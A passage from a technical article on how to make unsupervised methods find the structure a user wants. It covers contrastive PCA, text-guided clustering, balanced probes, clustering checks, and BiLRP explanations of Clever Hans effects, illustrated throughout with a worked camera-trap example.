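where C_X is the covariance matrix of the data under study and C_Y is that of the background. The number α sets the penalty for variance in the background, and at α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA.

Suppose the empty frames have only the usual scatter in their shape scores. The table gives the objective's value for each feature at α = 1.

| Background set | Brightness | Shape | First component |
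|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 9.25 | 1.25 | Brightness |
| Empty frames, half by day and half by night | 0 | 1 | Shape |
| Empty frames, all by day | 9 | 1 | Brightness |
| Deer and foxes, all by day | 9 | 0 | Brightness |

The empty frames taken by both day and night give the biologist what she needs. Empty frames taken only by day don't help at any value of α, because they contain no day/night difference to subtract. The last background set would suit the technician, since it removes differences between species and keeps differences in light.

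In one test, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two ordinary components mostly described the grass, but the zeros and ones formed separate clusters when other grass photographs were used as the background set. Photographs of the sky worked about as well, so the background only needs to vary in a similar way. In another test, they used protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, with untreated mice as the background. The method revealed two groups that largely matched whether the mice had Down syndrome. The evidence consists mainly of plots, and Abid and colleagues say users need to validate any pattern separately.

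de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, report that few people have adopted the method because it requires tuning. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, treat contrastive PCA as maximising a ratio, which in its simplest form is the variance in the data under study divided by the variance in the background. With the mixed empty frames, this ratio is 1 for brightness and 5 for shape, so shape comes first without any choice of α. But a ratio can also favour a very faint pattern if it happens to be almost absent from the background.

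The information bottleneck has a similar extension. Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, observe that people often find it easier to specify what is irrelevant than what is relevant. They add a variable Y⁻ for the irrelevant part and minimise

I(X;T) − β [ I(T;Y⁺) − γ I(T;Y⁻) ],

where T is the compressed code, Y⁺ is a variable that contains the relevant information, perhaps mixed with other things, and γ is the penalty for keeping irrelevant information. Suppose Y⁺ is a set of field notes that reveal both the species and the time of day, and Y⁻ is the time of day from the camera's clock. With β at 2, the objective takes these values:

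| Code | No side information (γ = 0) | Time marked as irrelevant (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Day / night | −1 | 1 |
| Deer / fox | −1 | −1 |
| All four combinations | −2 | 0 |

Without the clock, day/night and deer/fox are tied, and keeping all four combinations is best. With the clock, deer/fox is best.

Chechik and Tishby tested the method on messages from two newsgroups, one about PC hardware and one about Mac hardware, using messages from science newsgroups as the irrelevant data. Average accuracy in separating the two hardware groups rose from about 55% to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain is modest, and the science messages may not have contained much of what made the hardware groups hard to separate. Chechik and Tishby remark that using different irrelevant data amounts to asking a different question, as the choice of empty frames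 also showed.

### A sentence

A sentence takes less effort to provide than pairs or a second dataset. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, let the user write the criterion in ordinary language and choose the number of clusters. The procedure is:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, describes each image with the criterion in its prompt.
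2. A language model suggests a label for each description, then merges these labels into the requested number of cluster names.
3. The language model assigns each description to one of the names.

If the user doesn't like the result, she edits the sentence and runs the procedure again. Kwon and colleagues clustered one collection of 9,532 photographs of people in three ways and compared the results with those of SCAN, an older clustering method that doesn't accept a criterion from the user.

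| Criterion | Number of classes | SCAN | Text-guided clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 40 | 39.7% | 77.4% |
| Location | 10 | 35.9% | 82.2% |
| Mood | 4 | 25.0% | 79.3% |

The accuracies for location and mood come from 1,000 images that a person labelled. On artificial images of ten kinds of object, the text-guided method (98.7%) and SCAN (98.9%) did almost equally well. SCAN's inductive bias already favours the object in the foreground, so a written instruction to group images by object adds little.

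A sentence describing the purpose can also fail to exclude unwanted patterns. When Kwon and colleagues asked for clusters by occupation, the "craftsman" cluster had a gap of 27.2% between men and women, although the sample was balanced. Adding an instruction to ignore gender reduced the gap to 4.4%. They knew to add it because they had gender labels to check the clusters against.

*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) applies a similar idea to text. The user states a goal, such as grouping complaints about summaries by what was wrong with each summary, and a language model proposes many cluster descriptions. A model then checks which texts fit each description, and an optimisation program selects a set of descriptions that covers most texts with little overlap. The user can read the descriptions and see whether they address her goal.

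More recent work trains one model for the whole task. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned multimodal language models on about 280,000 small clustering problems, with stated criteria and two to four clusters each. It then tested them on new classes and on grouping the photographs of people by location, action and mood.

All these image methods depend on the vision model detecting the requested property. In Kwon and colleagues' procedure, the language model receives only the descriptions, so it cannot recover anything they leave out. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of day pictures and infrared night pictures, and the vision-language model names the animal correctly in 99% of the day pictures but only 60% of the night ones. The clusters would be right for at most about 80% of the collection, unless the descriptions contained other clues. The clusters would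 still be named "deer" and "fox", and their day pictures would look convincing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Kwon and colleagues got poor results from a captioning model that could not take the criterion into account, and strong results from two models that could. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* reports that its models generally did better when they received more tokens per image, which suggests that a short summary of an image can omit what the user asks about. Neither result shows how well these models detect a particular property, such as the species in a dark frame. Newer models probably detect more than those used in 2023.

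Even if the model has the information, it may not use the sentence as intended. When Canavan and colleagues asked language models for factual correctness, most of the methods they tested still followed political leaning. Those methods read activations or used the model's own labels, so the result may not apply to written descriptions. It is still a reason to inspect the clusters as well as their names.

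### Several answers to choose from

A user who can't describe her target in advance may still recognise it when she sees it. Abid and colleagues rely on this in contrastive PCA. Their program tries 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000, groups those that give similar results, and shows the user a few plots that differ from one another. They used this automatic procedure in all their experiments.

An analyst can also find a second grouping with ordinary k-means by removing the first. In the balanced collection of photographs, two-means first separates day from night. The analyst then subtracts each cluster's average from its members, which works like batch correction but doesn't require knowing when each photograph was taken. Running two-means again separates deer from foxes. The subtraction has the same drawback as batch correction if species and time of day are correlated.

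A few labels are enough to choose among the answers if one of them matches the target. A balanced split unrelated to species will agree with n labelled photographs by chance with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, since either group could be the deer. With 20 candidate splits, 19 of them unrelated to species, the chance that any of the 19 agrees with all ten of ten labels is less than 4%. Making sure that the right split is among the 20 is harder. If every candidate reflects light, scenery or the camera, the user can only choose the least bad one.

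### A few labels and a new last layer

With somewhat more labels, the biologist can keep a trained network fixed and replace only its last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. This is the same as training a linear probe, except that the biologist then uses the probe to make the predictions they need. The labelled examples should be balanced so that the nuisance feature does not help predict the target.

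To see why balance matters, suppose she trains a last layer by least squares on brightness and shape, using a large labelled set. Most of the deer were photographed by day and most of the foxes at night, with night-time deer and daytime foxes as the exceptions.

| Share of labelled photographs on which species and time coincide | Exceptions misclassified |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 2.3% |
| 80% | 6% |
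| 95% | 53% |
| 100% | almost all |

At 95%, shape alone would still identify 97.7% of the animals, but the last layer relies so heavily on brightness that it gets about half of the exceptions wrong. If the collection is symmetrical, only 25 of 1,000 labelled photographs would show deer at night and 25 would show foxes by day. She could keep those 50 and add 25 from each of the common combinations. Training on these 100 balanced photographs would give much better results on the exceptions than training on all 1,000.

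Kömen and colleagues found the same dependence on balance in tumour probes on real images, where the features stayed the same and only the make-up of the labelled set changed.

A new last layer can only use what the representation has kept. If the encoder had largely discarded a feature, as SimCLR did with the smaller of two digits, balancing the labels would not restore it, and the biologist would have to retrain more of the network or use a different one.

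### Removing a known nuisance

If the user knows what she wants to ignore and has a record of it, she can try to remove it from the representation. Batch correction does this by subtracting averages. Another simple approach is to find the direction from the average night photograph to the average day photograph and delete each photograph's position along it. An engineer can also prune parts of a network that respond to what the user wants to ignore, such as the text-sensitive parts of CLIP.

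In the balanced collection, the day/night direction contains only brightness, so deleting it leaves shape unchanged, and a threshold on the remaining score identifies 97.7% of the animals. If species and time coincide on 80% of the photographs, the average day photograph also looks more like a deer, so the direction includes some shape. Deleting it then lowers accuracy about as much as batch correction did.

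Accuracy falls because the biologist estimates the direction from the whole collection. If she compares daytime pictures of deer with nighttime pictures of deer, and does the same for foxes, the direction again reflects only brightness, and accuracy returns to 97.7%. Pairs of day and night pictures of the same tagged animals would give the same direction without species labels. Like batch correction, this fails if species and time coincide completely.

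Sometimes the nuisance carries part of the signal, so even removing it perfectly does harm. In the earlier example, the animal's brightness reveals the species only when combined with the time of day, so removing the time of day would make brightness useless.

The time of day can also be valid evidence of which animal is in a picture. Suppose the shape score is noisier than before, with a standard deviation of 1, so that shape alone identifies 84% of the animals. If 80% of fox pictures and 20% of deer pictures were taken at night, combining shape with the time of day raises accuracy to about 89%. But it makes the classifier miss 38% of the night-time deer, compared with 16% with shape alone. A biologist should therefore keep the time of day if she only wants the most correct labels overall, but remove it if she is studying how often deer come out at night.

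## How to check that learned structure serves its purpose

However the biologist specifies what she wants, the method may still group her images by light instead of by animal. The usual checks on unsupervised methods are unlikely to reveal this, because they don't involve the target. She can learn more from a small labelled sample and from tests of which parts of an image a model relies on.

### What the usual checks establish

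Held-out loss is the value of the objective on examples that the method did not train on, and it can reveal overfitting. The averages calculated earlier for the k-means objective, about 1.5 for the day/night split and about 9.5 for the deer/fox split, also hold for new photographs. The day/night split therefore generalises, and its held-out loss is far lower than that of the deer/fox split, which the biologist needs.

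The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is an example's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Analysts average this over all examples. Higher values are better, and the maximum is 1. The day/night split scores about 0.75 and the deer/fox split about 0.2. A split into all four combinations of species and time scores about 0.55, and the biologist could merge those groups to get a species split. An analyst who chose the number of groups by silhouette would therefore choose the day/night split.

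Scores like this contain assumptions about what a cluster looks like. *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings* (Färber, Günnemann and colleagues) points out that they usually mirror the objective of a particular clustering method, so that method tends to score higher than others. In single-cell studies, researchers try to remove batch effects and keep the biological differences. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) found that silhouette-based scores cannot reliably measure success at either.

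Stability is harder to dismiss, because it seems to require no definition of a good cluster. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of a method as the average distance between the clusterings it produces from two samples of the same source. A convenient distance is

d(C, C′) = min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ C(xᵢ) ≠ π(C′(xᵢ)) ],

where π is a way of matching the cluster names and the sum counts the examples on which the matched clusterings disagree. Two-means returns day/night from practically every sample of the photographs, so its instability is close to zero.

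A method can be stable and still return the wrong clusters. In one of von Luxburg's examples, the data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and k-means is set to find two. It merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) summarises the theoretical result that, if a method always finds the lowest value of its objective, its stability in large samples depends only on whether one solution or several reach that value.

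Dividing brightness by about 3 makes the day/night and deer/fox splits of the photographs almost equally good, so two-means would return the first from some samples and the second from others. The two splits disagree on half of the photographs, so if each appeared half the time, the instability would be about 0.25. An analyst who wanted stable results would reject this scaling and keep the original, under which two-means never separates the species. The biologist would do better to look at both splits, because the deer/fox split is the one she wants.

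### Class labels as a yardstick

Like Hennig, Färber and colleagues object to judging clustering methods only by whether they recover known classes, because other groupings may be just as valid. They clustered ALOI, a collection of 110,250 photographs of 1,000 objects, by colour. The program put 46 front views of three similar packets of baking mix in one cluster and 66 side and back views in another, instead of separating the three packets. This is a failure by the class labels, but the two clusters are easy to describe.

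Class labels can miss meaningful groups in the data. One collection of handwritten digits has ten classes, but a careful inspection revealed almost 30 meaningful groups, partly because people write the same digit in different ways. Scoring a method against class labels can also penalise it for setting outliers aside, since every outlier has a label too.

Färber and colleagues want test collections to have several sets of labels, such as object, colour and viewing angle, so that a method can get credit for finding any of them. They leave open how to score a grouping that nobody has labelled. Three of them, Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek, returned to the question in *Evaluation of Multiple Clustering Solutions* (2011), which proposes a system to connect automatic scores with a researcher's judgment.

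The objection is convincing when the aim is to compare algorithms fairly, which Färber and colleagues say is their concern, rather than any particular application. But the biologist wants to count deer, and a day/night split doesn't help her do that, though it may be a perfectly good discovery. Species labels are the right standard for her because she chose them to match her purpose. Time-of-day labels would also help, since high agreement between them and the clusters would explain low agreement with species.

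### Fifty labelled photographs

Suppose the biologist draws 50 photographs at random from the balanced collection and names the animal in each. She has already decided which group counts as deer. If the split has nothing to do with species, it should agree with her on about half of the photographs, give or take

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14.

Chance agreement will therefore fall between about 36% and 64% in roughly 95% of such samples. For a split that is right 95% of the time, the margin is about 6 points. Fifty labels are plenty to tell these two cases apart, and naming 50 animals might take her a few minutes. Telling a split that is 90% right from one that is 95% right would take a few hundred labels.

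The calculation changes if she looks at the labels before naming the groups. With two groups, she can call group 1 "deer" or "fox", and choosing whichever agrees better means that the score can never fall below 50%. For an unrelated split it averages 55.6%. It also reaches 64% in about 6.5% of samples, twice as often as it would if she had fixed the names in advance. This bias is small enough to ignore when the result is 95%, but not when it is 60%. (Burns and colleagues reported the better of two directions in the same way when they tested their search for truth in language models.)

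The bias grows quickly with the number of groups. Suppose she has ten groups with five labelled photographs in each, and she names every group after its more common animal. Groups unrelated to species would then appear to be right 69% of the time. With 25 groups and two labelled photographs in each, the figure is 75%. She can avoid this bias by naming the groups with some of her labels and calculating agreement on the rest.

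Overall agreement can also mislead when the target and the nuisance feature are correlated. If species and time of day coincide on 80% of the photographs, a day/night split will be right about 80% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. About ten of the 50 photographs will show deer at night or foxes by day. The day/night split will get all of these wrong, while a split by shape would get nearly all of them right, so they are more useful than the other 40 for telling the two splits apart.

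### Explaining why two images look alike

Labels can show that a model has failed, but they often don't show why. A model can also give correct answers for a bad reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues warned that standard performance scores may not distinguish such behaviour from a real solution. Most later work on the problem dealt with supervised models, whose outputs are easier to explain because each one is an answer to a stated question.

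People often use the representations of an encoder trained without labels to judge how similar two images are. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called BiLRP that traces this similarity back to pairs of features, one from each image.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the representation of a camera-trap photograph has two numbers, one for the printed stamp and one for the fox, and two photographs both have the representation (6, 2). Their similarity is the dot product,

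6 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 40,

and 36 of the 40 come from the stamp. The model is right that both photographs show a fox, but 90% of the similarity has nothing to do with the animal.

A deep network needs more work because its layers are not linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with an output and divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP runs LRP on every number in the representation, once for each image, and combines the results:

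BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one pixel map by every entry of the other, giving a score for each pair of pixels. Software usually adds up the scores over small patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most. In a simple type of network without constant terms, the scores add up exactly to the similarity.

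Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known explanation. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so they knew which pairs of digits should get high scores. BiLRP came closer to the correct pattern than three simpler methods did.

They then applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, and found several surprises. Two frames of a football video looked similar to the network partly because of the corner flag behind the player, and two frames of a golf video partly because of a small red object in the grass. From the similarity scores alone, an engineer would have concluded that the network was good at recognising a moving player.

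In other tests, explanations for the network's last layer covered only a few features of a face, such as the eyes or nose, while those for a middle layer covered more. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to identify people. They checked this using labels. A classifier built on the middle layer identified 62% of the faces in one collection, compared with 19% for one built on the last layer. It is probably best to use such explanations this way, to form suspicions that a separate test can confirm.

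The explanations also have limits. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the underlying method essentially replaces the network's calculations with a linear approximation around a reference input. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), which extends BiLRP to language, notes that BiLRP's robustness depends on passing relevance back reliably through every layer. A person also has to choose which pairs to inspect and decide whether the highlighted patches are relevant. BiLRP is probably most helpful for compact cues such as a stamp. Daylight affects the whole frame, so its contribution could be spread over many patches and easy to overlook.

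### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks and people with fish

In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used BiLRP to look for this problem in released image models. The detailed figures come from their 2024 preprint, which has the same main conclusions as the journal article.

One test simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed the disease. They computed representations with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and trained a linear classifier on them.

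| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Healthy or other cases wrongly called COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |

(Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight. The NIH images contain only one of them.)

The overall score would look promising to anyone who didn't know the data had two sources. The classifier raised far too many false alarms on the GitHub images, which were more varied and therefore closer to what a hospital would see. The 40% false alarm rate is 10 of only 25 images, so its margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, but even a rate of about 21% would be a serious problem.

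BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A separate analysis found that the classifier also relied on such annotations. In the NIH images, annotations systematically appeared in the upper right corner, and the classifier treated them as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub images without COVID-19 lacked that marking, so the classifier often labeled them positive. The main advantage of the BiLRP analysis over comparing subgroups is that it needs neither the source of each image nor a trained classifier.

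Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general-purpose models: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a close relative of SimCLR. They trained classifiers on each model's representation to tell apart eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish, and included a network trained with labels for comparison.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks with an added logo | Fish | Fish pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
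| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Many pictures of garbage trucks carried a textual logo in the lower left corner, and CLIP used it to judge them similar. Adding such a logo to every test image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for CLIP and by less than 1 point for the others. The errors also fit the explanation, since 55.1% of CLIP's mistakes on these images were trucks of other kinds labelled as garbage trucks. For the other models, the figure was below 15%. This is strong evidence, because the two sets of images were the same apart from the logo. (A passage in the preprint's supplement gives slightly different accuracies on the original trucks from those in its tables, but the drop for CLIP is similar.)

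The fish results are harder to interpret. People often pose with certain fish, and in the images that BiLRP explained, all three unsupervised models responded to the person more than to the fish. CLIP responded mostly to the face and the other two to the body. To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues selected the test pictures that contained people and reweighted them so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the species. Accuracy fell for every model, most of all for Barlow Twins.

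But accuracy also fell on pictures without people, from 86.2% to 81.9% for the network trained with labels. SimCLR did about equally well with people (78.6%) and without them (78.4%). The subsets contain different photographs and different mixtures of fish, so the drop does not measure the effect of people alone. The evidence that people affected accuracy is clearest for Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% on pictures without people and 75.6% on pictures with them. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins made mistakes on pictures with people, more than 70% of their wrong guesses were one of the six fish most often photographed with people. The figure for the network trained with labels was 55.4%.

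### A detector that failed on cleaner images

Factories often look for defects by measuring how much a product differs from defect-free examples. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind, D2Neighbors, which scores a photograph by its squared pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar defect-free photographs. They studied five products on which it did very well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

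The researchers analyzed what drove the detector's scores and found that it responded to defects, but also to irrelevant background pixels. They then separated coarse patterns from fine ones, known as high frequencies, and traced much of the irrelevant response to fine detail such as specks on a pill or wood grain. This suggested that the detector might fail if the fine detail changed.

They tested this by changing only the software that shrank the photographs. The new software smoothed the images as it shrank them, which removed noise and would normally count as an improvement. The detector then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

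Better images can have this effect. Suppose noise adds 70 to every product's score and a defect adds another 30. Normal products then score 70 and defective ones 100, so a threshold of 85 separates them. If smoothing reduces the contribution of noise to 20, a defective product scores only 50 and the detector lets it pass. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, stresses that a detector can fail when noise decreases, although engineers tend to worry about noise increasing.

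PatchCore, a more complex detector that compares features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, also got worse. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Blur added, original resizing | Blur added, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
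| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

### The repairs

As a repair, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every photograph before training and using the detector, so it could no longer rely on fine detail. With the blur (last two columns), performance recovered almost completely, and PatchCore did better than it had at the start.

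For CLIP, they looked in an early layer for the filters that responded most to text and removed them.

| Filters removed | Trucks | Trucks with an added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten filters eliminated nearly all the damage from the logo without lowering accuracy on the original images. Removing 20 made the classifier equally accurate on both sets, but lowered its accuracy on the original images. An engineer would therefore need labelled images of trucks, with and without logos, to know when to stop removing filters. The preprint reports this repair only for the trucks, not for the fish or the X-rays.

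Kauffmann and colleagues argue that developers should make such repairs in the unsupervised model, because otherwise everyone who builds on it has to repeat them. BIFOLD calls widely used foundation models a single point of failure for the same reason. The argument is good when hardly anyone needs the removed feature, but text is often useful. Someone who sorts photographs of shopfronts by name would want the filters that make the truck classifier worse, and the blur might hide hairline cracks that a factory is looking for. Repairing a shared model commits all its users to one purpose, so it seems safer for the developer to release the original as well.

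### The algorithm or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues also claim that these faults come more from the learning algorithm than from the data. CLIP relied on logos that SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not use, and the training tasks plausibly explain what each model relies on. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces help with that. A person in the middle of a picture remains in most crops, which helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match altered copies of the same picture.

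This comparison is not enough to establish the whole claim, because the models differed in their training data as well as their algorithms. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, which might contain more logos and faces. Separating the effects of data and algorithm would require training several algorithms on the same images, and then one algorithm on several collections.

All three versions of the D2Neighbors detector used the same photographs and differed only in how they combined the differences between pixels. When the resizing changed, F1 fell by 0.19 for the version that used absolute differences and by 0.08 for the one that used fourth powers. Fourth powers give more weight to a few large differences, such as a scratch, and less to small differences spread over the whole image. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the effect of changing the images also depended on the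 method. Random bits added to the images ruined SimCLR's features but hardly affected an autoencoder.

The data still mattered a great deal in the X-ray study, because every COVID-19 image came from GitHub and none came from NIH. In the training set, 62% of the GitHub images showed the disease, so any cue to an image's source was also a strong cue to the diagnosis. A representation that encoded a lot of text would have done less harm if the sources had been balanced, as the experiments on hospital signatures also showed.

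The claim seems to explain why a model makes one cue more prominent than another, at least for the detectors. It explains the errors users see less convincingly, because those also depend on whether the cue happens to correlate with the target in the users' training data. Developers have more control over the algorithm and users have more control over the labelled sample, so each can fix part of the problem.

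### Further checks and what they can miss

Breaking results down by subgroup exposed the problem with the X-rays. This takes little work if somebody has recorded the source, camera or time of each example, but it can't be done for anything nobody recorded. The subgroups also quickly become small. With 50 labelled photographs from ten cameras, the biologist has about five per camera, or one or two for each combination of camera, species and time.

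Changing one nuisance feature at a time, as with the added logo, gives clearer evidence about causes. In the invented collection, she could darken each daytime photograph and see whether its group changed. Nearly every photograph would change groups if the split were by day and night, and hardly any would if it were by shape. This test doesn't need species labels. But an edit may be unrealistic. A darkened daytime picture differs from an infrared one, and a model could ignore the darkening and still depend on whether a picture is infrared.

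She could also add a distractor whose values she knows, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed". Suppose she adds a third measurement that is +2 for a random half of the photographs and −2 for the rest, and runs two-means again. If two-means grouped the photographs by the added measurement, that would show that the method is easily distracted. But it would still return day and night, because that difference (±3) is larger. The method would seem to resist distraction only because it was already grouping by a stronger distractor. The strength of the added distractor is also arbitrary, since a large enough one will displace any target.

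Every score needs a suitable baseline. The obvious one is guessing, but untrained networks have been a surprisingly strong baseline in tests of sparse autoencoders. When a nuisance feature overlaps with the target, the biologist should also measure how well that feature alone predicts the target. If time of day predicts the species of 80% of the animals, a method that gets 82% right adds little, even though guessing would get 50%.

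Developers of a representation meant for many users usually report results on several downstream tasks. But a high average can hide failure on the one task a user cares about, and a representation may do well on several tasks with similar targets by capturing the same cue. It helps to measure the target and the nuisance separately. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* did this for 16 methods on 13 tasks, using some metrics to measure how well batch effects were removed and others to measure how much biological variation remained. Both kinds are necessary because a method that gave every cell the same representation would remove the batch effect perfectly but would also remove all the biological variation.

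### An order of work

These checks cost least when somebody plans them before training. Chang and colleagues recommend settling the whole plan for modelling and validation at the outset, partly because a forgotten measurement or test set can force a team to start again. For a project like the biologist's, a sensible order would be:

1. State the purpose. Write down the target, how it should show in the data, the likely nuisance features and the most costly kind of error. Decide what result would be good enough.
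2. Set aside a random sample before any other processing. Label it for the target and for the main nuisance features, and add extra examples of rare combinations such as night-time deer.
3. Choose the variables, scale, augmentations or pairs for a stated reason. Keep a record of every version tried.
4. Check that the pattern is real, using held-out data and resampling. If several groupings compete, keep them all for the next step.
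5. Measure agreement with the target and with each nuisance feature. Name the groups with one part of the labels and calculate agreement on another, then compare the result with guessing and with the nuisance alone.
6. Break the results down by subgroup, and look hardest at examples where the target and the nuisance disagree.
7. Find out what the model relies on. Inspect typical and odd members of each group, use an explanation method if one suits the model, and test each suspicion by changing one thing at a time.
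8. Make repairs, then test again with labels that have played no part so far.
9. Keep checking after deployment, and repeat the tests whenever the equipment, software or purpose changes.

Fresh labels matter in step 8 because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the biologist tried 20 splits that had nothing to do with species and kept the one that agreed best with her 50 labels, its agreement would average about 63%, even if she had fixed in advance which group stood for which species. On another 50 labels, its agreement would average about 50%.

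Monitoring needs more than one kind of evidence. A factory could keep 50 products with known defects and photograph them again each month with its current equipment and software. The detector would miss about two of them at its original error rate and about 13 after the change in resizing, an increase too large to be chance. The factory would need new photographs each time, because stored ones that the old software had already shrunk would not reveal the fault.

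Tracking the anomaly scores can reveal the problem even sooner, and without labels, because the smoother images lowered the scores of good and bad products alike. Neither check would find a new kind of defect that the detector had never been able to detect. To find those, somebody has to inspect a random sample of the products that the detector passed.
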